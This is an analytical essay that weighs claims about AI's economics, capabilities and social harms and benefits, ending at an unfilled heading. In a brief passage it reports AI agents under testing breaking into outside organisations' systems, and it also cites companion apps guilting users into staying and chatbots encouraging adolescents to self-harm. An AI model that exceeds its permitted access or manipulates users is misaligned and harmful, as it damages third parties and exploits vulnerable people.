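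*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, has about the fastest growth path anyone has seriously proposed. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and in the meantime they let the economy grow with AI that outperforms top human experts.

James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please!, thinks superintelligence could well come soon. But in *FP! Week In Review #41*, he objects to the economic result, in which output grows by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives a somewhat different figure of about 85% growth by 2032–33.

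On Pethokoukis's figures, the economy at the end of 2037 would be about 48 times as large as at the end of 2031. At an elasticity of 0.5, that is possible only if AI does about 98% of all work, or about 86% if every displaced worker moves to the tasks that remain. But with employment at 12%, most displaced workers clearly haven't moved. If human work were still the bottleneck, employers would offer enormous wages for it, and far more people would probably have jobs. The scenario makes sense only if machines can do almost everything, including physical work. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work at the start of 2030 and none of it is physical, so a great deal would have to change in two or three years.

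The investment needed is also hard to imagine. If people invested half of everything they produce and machines improved by 10% a year, doubling output in a year would require each dollar of equipment to produce $1.90 of output annually. That is nearly five times as much as today, and equipment would have to pay for itself in a little over six months. In the scenario, the number of AIs doubles once or twice a year, which is plausible for copies of a program if there are enough chips to run them. But power stations, mines and chip factories, which now take years to build, would have to multiply almost as fast.

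Pethokoukis's own argument is mostly about politics. He is certain that such growth would provoke an intense public backlash, and notes that Rhode Island has just regulated self-checkouts to protect jobs. New York has also imposed a one-year moratorium on very large new data centres. Growth models leave out public consent, which is an especially serious omission for a plan that needs two governments to stay in office, or at least in agreement, while most of their citizens lose their jobs. One possible reply is that fast growth would give governments plenty of money to compensate people. The plan doesn't claim that success is likely either, and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%.

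He goes further and suggests that one absurd premise may discredit a whole scenario. That doesn't follow here, because the case for delaying superintelligence rests on its dangers, which would be the same if the economy grew slowly. His objection also weakens the predicted growth rate more than the idea of a transformed economy. If backlash and building times cut growth to a tenth of the scenario's rate, the economy would still grow by 5–10% a year, faster than the US economy grew in 1999.

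## The argument that AI does not do what is claimed for it

Critics who think AI companies are deceiving the public often claim that language models only imitate understanding, that some AI products try to predict things that can't be predicted, and that investors have overpaid for the whole industry. Each claim needs different evidence. A much better language model would weaken the first claim, but it would be little evidence that software can predict who will commit a crime. Investors could also lose most of their money even if the technology works.

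### Do language models only imitate understanding?

The best-known argument that they do comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means random. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to the probability that they go together, without any reference to what they mean. The argument has four steps:

1. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings.
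2. Language models train only on forms.
3. Nobody can learn meanings from forms alone.
4. A model can therefore only recombine forms, and any meaning in its output comes from the reader.

Bender and Alexander Koller had defended the third step in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by cable. The octopus listens in until it knows the patterns well enough to impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to fight it off with sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older version of the argument by Stevan Harnad, in which somebody tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

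The fourth step relies on people's tendency to see a mind behind fluent text. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) describes Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a simple chat program from 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' words into questions. Weizenbaum was astonished that people, including professionals, thought it had empathy.

#### Evidence against the argument

If the argument is only about meaning, no test result can refute it, since a system could pass every test and still understand nothing. It would then also reveal little about AI's effect on society, which depends on what models do. But Bender, Gebru and colleagues also claimed that models passed tests of understanding by exploiting accidental clues, and that removing the clues exposed this. Researchers can test that claim, and success on tasks where familiar word patterns lead to the wrong answer would count against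 it.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, designed tasks of this kind around invented languages. They described each language's rules in ordinary prose, chose features that are rare or unknown in real languages, and gave no examples of the correct output. They ran five models (counting one twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning) 50 times on each rule. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations exactly matched a complicated answer key.

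These results are preliminary, cover only some of the planned rules and include many failures. Zimmerman and colleagues say they found abstraction, and that this isn't evidence of humanlike understanding. But they were testing the claim that models can never get beyond surface patterns, and a few clear successes are enough to refute that.

Practical results are also hard to reconcile with the strong claim. Williams notes that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026. The models had read about similar flaws, but they couldn't have copied descriptions of these. Engineers can check that each one exists. The recent mathematical proofs are equally hard to explain as copying.

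The second step is also out of date. The blogger segyges objects in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that people use the argument to dismiss all language models, including those that meet its own conditions for connecting words to the world. Many current models train on images as well as text. Companies also reward them for code that runs correctly, which is feedback from something other than language.

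#### How defenders answer

One argument is that a model can get the right result by the wrong process. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers gave reasoning models the exact procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The models still failed at about the same number of discs as they did without it. Critics replied that a ten-disc solution takes 1,023 moves, so the models may have run out of space to write it. The evidence on whether models really reason was still contradictory in July 2026, which exasperated the reporter of Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026). Such failures show that models are unreliable, but they are weaker evidence that models lack understanding, because a person who loses track after several hundred moves may still understand the puzzle.

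Another answer is that language models have "neither understanding nor communicative intent", as Bender and Hanna write in *The AI Con*. Lupyan (2025) quotes this line in *Large language models have learned to use language* and rejects it. The 2021 paper explains that intent matters because nobody is accountable for the truth of a sentence that nobody meant. Rehak adds that a chatbot can't lie, because lying requires knowing the truth, so people should direct their complaints to the company that runs it. Higher test scores don't affect this point. A lawyer who files a precedent that a chatbot invented is still responsible for it, however good the chatbot usually is.

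Bender has also objected to how people use the phrase. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, she told IEEE Spectrum that it referred only to large language models, not to all AI, and that she hadn't meant it as an insult.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) agrees with her that even advanced models have no commitment to truth, but argues that the parrot comparison no longer fits models that work through a problem. It also warns that the comparison could weaken demands for regulation, since parrots seem harmless. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) rejects the critics' standard for understanding, and says that they have built their own theories of language into the word "understand".

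The argument that language models only parrot text has been a poor guide to what AI can do. Whether models understand anything is still an open question, partly because people mean different things by "understand." But a bank can decide whether to let an AI agent issue refunds without answering that question, as long as it knows how often the agent makes mistakes.

### Predicting people's futures

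Many of the products that Narayanan and Kapoor called "AI snake oil" don't generate text at all. They predict what will happen to a person, and an institution then acts on the prediction. Courts use such software when deciding whom to release before trial, and employers use it to screen applicants. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) call this *predictive optimization*, and their paper *Against Predictive Optimization* makes seven criticisms of it. The core of their case is:

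- Developers justify the software by saying that it predicts accurately.
- Much of what happens to people depends on chance and on facts that nobody recorded, which limits the accuracy of any method.
- Even an accurate prediction may lead to a bad decision.
- The justification therefore fails unless the developers can show otherwise in the particular case.

The Fragile Families Challenge, a scientific competition with results published in 2020, supports the second premise. Researchers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of some 4,200 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect, the best models scored about 0.2 on two outcomes and about 0.05 on the rest. A simple formula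 with four inputs did nearly as well.

A well-known example illustrates the third premise. A model trained on the records of pneumonia patients predicted that those with asthma were less likely to die. The prediction was correct because hospitals had given asthma patients intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put the asthma patients in danger.

#### COMPAS

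American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared it with simpler methods on records from Broward County, Florida. About 45% of the defendants there were arrested again within two years.

| Method | Correct predictions per 1,000 defendants |
|---|---|
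| Guessing that nobody will be arrested again | About 550 |
| One untrained person, on average | 621 |
| COMPAS | 652 |
| A formula using only age and number of previous convictions | 668 |
| Majority vote of 20 untrained people | 670 |

COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, is wrong about 350 of every 1,000 defendants. It gets about 100 more right than making the same prediction for everyone would. A simple formula that uses only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions is about as accurate. Reoffending is also measured by arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

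The company behind COMPAS replied that its risk score uses only six inputs and that the study confirmed its accuracy. Later research found that people do worse than algorithms when they aren't told after each guess whether they were right, and in court they usually aren't. A tool also doesn't have to be very accurate to improve on the people it advises. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) estimated from New York City data that an algorithm could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing any more of them. It is therefore too strong to say that this kind of software "cannot work". A simple formula may help a judge, but on the evidence, courts have no reason to buy a complicated one.

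Predictive policing has even worse figures. Rehak reports that in some cases fewer than 1% of its predictions were accurate, and blames the assumption that crime follows fixed laws as physical processes do. The percentage is slightly misleading, because crime is rare in any small area on a given day. If the usual chance is one in 1,000, software that finds places where it is one in 200 is five times better than chance, even though only 0.5% of its predictions are accurate. But officers would still gain very little from such software, because they would find nothing on 199 visits out of 200.

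Better AI would make only a limited difference to these products. It could extract more from case notes and other records, but even a superintelligence couldn't extract information about accidents that haven't happened yet or quarrels that nobody wrote down.

Other products fail for reasons that engineers could fix. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an AI tool that Toronto used to predict when a public beach would be safe, with very bad results. Water quality depends on things like rain and sewage, so somebody could build a better tool. Some products sold as AI may not contain any. A 2022 report on German public administration, quoted by Rehak, found that projects described as AI often used conventional software.

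### Spending, revenue and profit

One argument is that AI is a financial bubble. Technology companies spend far more on data centres than customers pay for AI, and they can only recover that spending if revenue multiplies within a few years. Most customers can't yet see an effect on their own profits, so they may refuse to pay much more. If they do, AI companies are worth far less than investors have paid for them.

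Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The two largest developers of language models earned much less. The table gives their results for July to September 2026, from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

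| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | $1.09 |

Anthropic's figures come from its filing with the US stock market regulator, and OpenAI's come from press reports of a presentation to investors. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives OpenAI's loss as $13.5 billion. The lower loss figure matches the company's adjusted margin of −109%, so it probably excludes some costs included in the higher one.

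At this rate, the two companies' combined revenue is about $108 billion a year, roughly a seventh of the $725 billion that the four big spenders planned to invest in 2026. This comparison overstates the gap, because data centres last several years and also do work other than running these companies' models. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, the 2026 investment has to bring in about $190 billion a year after running costs. That is still more than the two companies' combined revenue, and it doesn't include the return needed on any other year's investment.

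Anthropic's net loss makes its business look much worse than it is. The company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, $72.4 billion of the loss was a non-cash charge, mostly on notes that investors could exchange for shares. Those notes became more valuable as Anthropic's value rose, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss. The operating loss was only $0.7 billion, compared with $8.1 billion for all of 2025.

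The larger risk is Anthropic's spending commitments. The Tech Portal puts its commitments for purchases and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate, though the company also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, so the 47% growth that followed was already a slowdown.

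In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. The company's shareholders are therefore betting partly on the transformative view. If AI instead spreads over decades, as electricity did, it could be a great success and still earn money too slowly to pay for chips that wear out or become obsolete in a few years.

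OpenAI's growth may have stalled. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in October the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* gives $70 billion as a projection for the end of the year, so the apparent drop may come from confusing a forecast with a result. But Landymore's December article says revenue was still $50 billion at the end of November, 20% below what the company had hoped for.

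Some of the industry's money also returns to the companies that invested it. Nvidia, Microsoft and other suppliers bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale, and Anthropic spends most of its money on computing. A supplier can report sales that its own investment helped pay for. But these investments don't explain most of Anthropic's revenue. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September.

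### What business customers gain

McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Critics can fairly say that wider use hasn't yet led more companies to report an effect on profit. But the figure counts only whether there was an effect, so it would stay the same even if the 37% had gained ten times as much as the year before. Companies that are still reorganising might also see no gain in profit yet, as the productivity J-curve predicts. And if every competitor saves the same amount, customers may get the benefit through lower prices.

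A more famous figure, that 95% of companies get no return from generative AI, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report draws on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior managers at conferences and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects. The sample is small, and people who attend such conferences may not be typical.

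The report's numbers don't support the usual news claim that 95% of pilot projects had failed. The report found that 60% of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a measurable benefit. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% had never run a pilot. The report also found that about 40% of organisations had put general chatbots such as ChatGPT into use.

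The standard for success was also demanding, since it required a measurable financial effect within about six months. Many employees used their own chatbot accounts for work, and any time they saved would not have counted. Project NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, and the report recommends agents that learn and remember as the solution. The 95% figure therefore supports the conclusion that few companies had made specialised AI tools profitable by early 2025, but it is poor evidence that AI is useless.

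### A bubble in a useful technology

A bubble means that investors paid too much, and they can pay too much even for a technology that works. In the 1840s, British investors rushed into railway shares, which lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament authorised in 1846, but the lines they did build changed how people travelled and traded. Similarly, the Nasdaq, a stock market dominated by technology companies, fell 78% between 2000 and 2002, but internet use kept growing.

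If their owners went bankrupt, AI data centres would probably leave less behind than railways and fibre-optic networks did. Tracks and cables were useful for decades after their first owners went bankrupt, but AI chips lose most of their value within several years. The buildings, the power connections and engineers' knowledge of how to build models would last longer.

Share prices are also too erratic to measure usefulness. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion. By mid-November, some were considering $1.1 trillion, The Paypers reports. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The next day they opened 34% higher and, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), closed at $97.17. Nothing that happened to Claude in those weeks could explain these swings.

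High revenue shows that customers want a product, but they can want it for reasons that don't benefit society. Cigarette companies have earned large profits for more than a century. Opposing law firms can both pay for AI without their clients gaining anything. A company may also buy AI because its competitors have, or because its directors believe the advertising. Renewals are better evidence than first purchases because the customer has tried the product by then, but even a satisfied customer may be using it in ways that harm others.

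Revenue can also understate a product's value. PYMNTS reports that only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it. The other billion or so generate little revenue beyond some advertising, whether ChatGPT helps them understand a medical letter or gives them bad advice about it.

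## The argument that AI does more harm than good

Critics can accept that AI works and still think the world would be better off without it. They claim that its total harms exceed its total benefits, so a single proven harm or benefit can't settle the question. Researchers have measured some of the harms and benefits well, but nobody has added them up convincingly.

### What a claim of net harm requires

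To support such a claim, someone has to list the costs and benefits, compare them with what would have happened without AI, and decide how to weigh the losers against the winners. We can write the total as

net effect = Σ wᵢ × (how well off person i is with AI − how well off they would be without it),

where wᵢ is the weight that person i's gain or loss receives.

People can easily get this comparison wrong by assuming that life now without AI would be the same as life before it. American school test scores began to fall about a decade before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't be responsible for the whole decline. What would happen without AI also differs from person to person. A lonely teenager who confides in a chatbot might otherwise have called a friend or talked to nobody.

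Whether an AI product does more harm than good can depend on how much weight each person's gains and losses get. Suppose a product saves 1,000 people $50 each and costs ten people $3,000 each. The winners gain $50,000 and the losers lose $30,000, so the product passes what economists call the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do. But if the losers are poor enough that a dollar matters twice as much to them, their loss counts as $60,000 and the harm outweighs the benefit. Some people reject this kind of sum altogether when the loss is a death and the gain is that a million emails get written slightly faster.

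Anyone making the list also has to specify which kinds of AI it covers, since software that reads breast scans and a chatbot that acts as a user's girlfriend have almost no harms or benefits in common.

### How a useful product can do harm

A useful product can harm people who never bought it. For example, AI may be well worth the money to a company that uses it to generate thousands of fake reviews. In 2026, AI agents that leading companies were testing broke into the computer systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. Those organisations had to deal with the consequences, although they had not bought the agents or agreed to the risk.

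A product can also make its users worse off if they keep using it only because being the one person without it would be worse. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) measured this for social media. American students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept it. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up. Ordinary measures of consumer benefit would include the $59 but not the $28.

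Something similar may be happening with homework. According to *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay by a critic of AI in schools, students who would rather not use AI can feel trapped into using it when classmates get better marks with less work. Opposing law firms that write more and more motions have the same problem.

Harm can also come from those who control the technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes leading AI research as controlled by a few very large companies, backed by investors and government agencies. Even if these companies now sell useful products at fair prices, they may later use their position against the public. This harm is hard to list because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

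### Learning and skills

The best evidence of harm is about learning, but the results are mixed. The table shows how people did when they had to work without AI. Most results are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.3 SD would lift an average student above about 62% of the others.

| Learners | AI they used | Later results without AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 high-school students in Turkey | A chatbot that gave answers | −17% in an exam |
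| The same trial | A chatbot that gave hints | No detectable loss |
| 585 American adults | GPT-5, for 11 problems with fractions | −0.20 SD |
| Secondary pupils in China | Whatever they chose, for at least six months | −20%, or −1.4 SD |
| 211 American undergraduates | ChatGPT, for up to 35 minutes | +0.21 SD after a week |
| Pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools | A tutor that coached them | +0.06 to 0.08 SD over a year |
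| Students at 19 universities | Tools designed by their own lecturers | +0.32 SD |

The other studies here are randomised trials, but *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used up to 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county. Pupils started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in each new user's marks with changes in non-users' marks. Among AI users, homework scores rose by 18% and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but exam marks fell. About 80% of AI users finished their homework so quickly, and did so well on it, that AI had probably done it for them. Exam marks fell only slightly among users who spent as long on homework as non-users.

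The main weakness is that pupils chose whether to use AI. Someone who was losing interest in school might have started using it and stopped studying around the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that the two groups had almost identical marks beforehand, and that a fall of this size was extremely rare among pupils who didn't use AI. The 1.4 SD figure also makes the loss look bigger than it is, because marks averaged over several subjects vary less than marks in one. On the more usual single-subject scale, the loss is about half as large.

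*The 50 Percent Problem* overstates the results for China's entrance exams. It reports that overall performance fell by 24% and 18%, but these estimates are for pupils who had used AI for at least two years, and few had. The average loss among all AI users was about 7%.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence of a much smaller loss. In the better designed of its two experiments with fractions, the researchers took the AI away without warning before the last three problems. People who had used it solved 71% of those problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Among AI users, those who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The claim that AI reduces persistence is less secure, since AI users skipped only slightly more problems in this experiment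 and the difference could be chance. The session lasted about 15 minutes and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so the results are a poor guide to the effects of AI over years of schooling.

The Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues is the clearest evidence that design matters. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the chatbot that gave answers raised practice scores by 48%, and the one that gave hints raised them by 127%. Only the students who used the first chatbot did measurably worse on the exam.

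*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain in the table. Lecturers built whatever AI tools they thought would help their classes, such as simulated clients for students to interview or tutors that asked questions. The researchers randomly chose which classes got these tools first, and measured learning mostly through supervised paper exams. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59 SD, so the true gain could be very small or very large. Students in the comparison classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots. If so, the trial shows that well-designed AI is better than what students would otherwise do in 2026, but not whether they would learn more in a world without AI.

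A well-designed AI tutor doesn't help students who ignore it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that pupils in Tennessee made similar gains on a practice website with or without its AI tutor. When pupils made a mistake during an exercise session, they messaged the tutor only 17% of the time. The undergraduates in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) were keener to use AI, and most of them asked ChatGPT to explain things. The 9% of AI users who only had it do the work submitted much better essays at first, but they had lost that advantage when they wrote without help a week later.

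Skilled adults may lose ability too, though the evidence is limited. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a much-discussed study of 19 experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. But the patients differed before and after, and the doctors' detection of advanced growths didn't significantly worsen. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which adults who had used AI did no worse afterwards without it, and the less educated among them did slightly better.

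### Companion chatbots and mental health

Companion chatbots, such as the characters on Character.AI, are designed for friendship or romance. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 users surveyed at the start answered again. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't fully rule out that those who left were different. The study also can't rule out that people's lives got worse for another reason and they turned to a chatbot because of it.

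*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites an experiment in which heavier chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use. Participants largely chose how much to chat, so this association doesn't establish that heavier use caused these problems.

Harm is harder to find when researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. But three weeks with an assigned companion may be very different from a year with one the user chose, and a trial this small would miss harm that affects one person in a hundred.

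The same paper cites an audit of six companion apps. Five used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye, for instance by making them feel guilty, and these messages kept people chatting longer. The audit is good evidence of how the products work, but a longer chat isn't harmful in itself.

The most alarming figures concern teenagers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* discusses a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Researchers would need the conversations to know what the chatbots wrote, and a comparison group to know whether the chatbots led to more self-harm. But if even a tenth of the reports are accurate, chatbots have encouraged about one adolescent in 70 to self-harm.

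Therapy chatbots, which lead users through exercises from established treatments, have stronger evidence behind them than companion chatbots. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, finds that therapy chatbots can reduce symptoms in the short term, though results vary a lot between trials. The review considers dependence on companion chatbots to be documented for some groups of users, but no one has yet measured how much harm companions cause across a population. The evidence that they relieve loneliness is also weak. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three trials with 190 participants in total, some of whom had robots instead of chatbots. Its estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with both a large benefit and a large harm.

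### Scientific publishing and public information

AI makes text much easier to write but only slightly easier to check. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (*Scientific production in the era of large language models*, 2025) studied about two million papers from three websites where scientists post work before formal review. Scientists who appeared to have started using language models then posted about a third more papers on one site and over 50% more on the other two. Complex prose was a sign of quality in papers written without AI, but among papers written with it, those with the most complex prose were less likely to be published in a journal.

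The researchers identified AI use from the wording of abstracts, and scientists may start using AI just when they have more to publish. Some of the extra output is a benefit, since the largest increases were among researchers in Asia, many of whom had struggled with English. The harm depends on how many of the additional papers are good. If 20 of every 100 papers used to be worth reading and AI adds 33 that aren't, readers have to go through a third more papers to find the same 20.

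In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found a surge in papers, many of them poor, that used a large American health survey to link one factor, such as a vitamin, to one disease. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Of 28 links to depression, only 13 remained statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of links that researchers had tested. The timing suggests that AI helped write the papers, but the team couldn't prove it, and companies that sell fake or formulaic papers existed long before ChatGPT.

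Narayanan and Kapoor describe a wider worry, the "production-progress paradox", in their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* They were less worried about elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they found that half of the AI-made images, videos and recordings in their sample weren't meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The tools have improved since that 2024 sample.

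### Electricity and its local effects

Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, according to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which expected the share to reach 6.7–12% by 2028. These figures include data centres used for purposes other than AI, such as storing photographs and streaming films.

One person's use of a chatbot takes very little electricity. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, a week of messages from the average ChatGPT user in 2025, who sent 26, would use about as much electricity as a microwave oven does in 22 seconds. Google's figure leaves out the electricity for training models, and an agent that works for hours uses far more than a single reply.

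The clearest costs are regional. PJM runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States and holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available. Its independent market monitor recalculated one auction as if existing and forecast data centres had needed no power, and found in 2025 that they had raised the cost of one year's supply by $9.3 billion, to $14.7 billion. That is about $140 per person, although businesses pay part of it, and many of these people may never use the AI they help pay for.

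The calculation assumes that nothing else changes, but growing demand has had the opposite effect in other places. Researchers at the Berkeley laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that American states whose electricity use grew fastest tended to have smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the network. Data centres therefore seem to raise bills mainly where spare capacity has run out. Regulators can make data centre owners pay for new power stations, so this harm is easier to fix than most of the others.

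### A measured medical benefit

Some of AI's benefits are as well documented as its harms. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their breast scans read with AI support or by the usual two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. The final results, from early 2026, showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings, which suggests that the AI wasn't missing dangerous ones. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms, and the trial wasn't designed to show whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths.

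We can't weigh the cancers found early against the exam marks lost in China without deciding how many lost marks equal one cancer found early. We may not need to, because the software that read the scans isn't used for homework, so a society could keep it and still restrict AI for homework. Net harm matters most for decisions that affect many uses at once, such as whether to build more data centres or train a more capable general model.

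### "Progress" and the case for refusal

Watters argues that the story of inevitable progress keeps the public out of decisions about technology, because it leaves people to adapt to technology instead of choosing it. Following the historian David Noble, she also argues that the story protects scientists and engineers from political scrutiny.

Noble's main example was the automation of machine tools after the Second World War. One method recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back, which left the machinist in charge. Another, numerical control, used instructions that programmers wrote in an office. Noble argued that numerical control won partly because the US Air Force paid for it and managers wanted power over the shop floor. Numerical control could also cut complicated shapes that no machinist could make by hand. The case shows that owners' interests can influence which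 technology succeeds, but not that they always decide it.

Rehak holds companies responsible for what their chatbots write, and for the same reason objects to saying that an AI "decided" something. The phrase draws attention away from the organisation that bought or built the system for its own purposes. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from a history of warfare, in which technology opens a door and people choose whether to go through it. He adds that those who want to go through may pay others to open it.

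Critics who favour refusing AI mostly want to refuse particular uses of it. Writing About Our Generation's *On Refusing AI* proposes keeping AI-generated content out of Wikipedia, publishing and video games, and keeping AI companies' facilities out of people's neighbourhoods. It cites the Hollywood strikes of 2023. The writers' agreement that followed restricts how studios can use AI but doesn't ban it. Writers may use AI with the studio's consent, but a studio can't require them to.

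### Replies to the argument

Defenders of AI answer that refusing it also harms people. If the Swedish results hold elsewhere, a health service that turned down AI-supported screening would miss about 140 more cancers for every 100,000 women it screened. Those women couldn't protest, because nobody would know who they were. This is a strong reply to people who would refuse all AI, but it does little to answer those who object only to companion chatbots for children.

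Another reply is that refusing AI doesn't work. In *Anti-Luddism*, the investor Marc Tarpenning compares new technology to a genie that nobody can put back in its bottle, and points out that the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, lost. That was partly because the government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. A single person or school that gives up AI may also fall behind, as the TikTok experiment suggests. But the same experiment suggests that people sometimes want a rule that binds everyone, and countries have agreed to such rules before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led nearly all of them to give up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, with the help of affordable substitutes. An agreement on AI would be harder, because AI has no obvious substitute and countries want it for their armies.

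The Luddites are also the usual example of people who condemned a technology that later made almost everyone richer. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages then began to keep up with output. The machines eventually benefited workers, but many of the people who objected to them didn't live to see it. Whether the Luddites were wrong depends on how much workers of their time should count compared with later generations.

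Some critics of earlier technologies were plainly mistaken, and others were right. In 1971, Britain's Medical Research Council declined to fund research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), partly because it doubted that the method was safe. More than ten million children have since been born through IVF. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but an official committee found no good reason to ban it, and industry paid for most of the research on it over the next four decades. The United States banned it for road vehicles in 1996. McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of the average American alive in 2015 by two to three points.

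Independent measurements would have exposed the harm from lead much earlier. AI companies now hold most of the records of people's conversations with chatbots. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* calls for independent long-term research and for public monitoring of these products after release.

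## What experts and the public forecast, and how forecasts have fared

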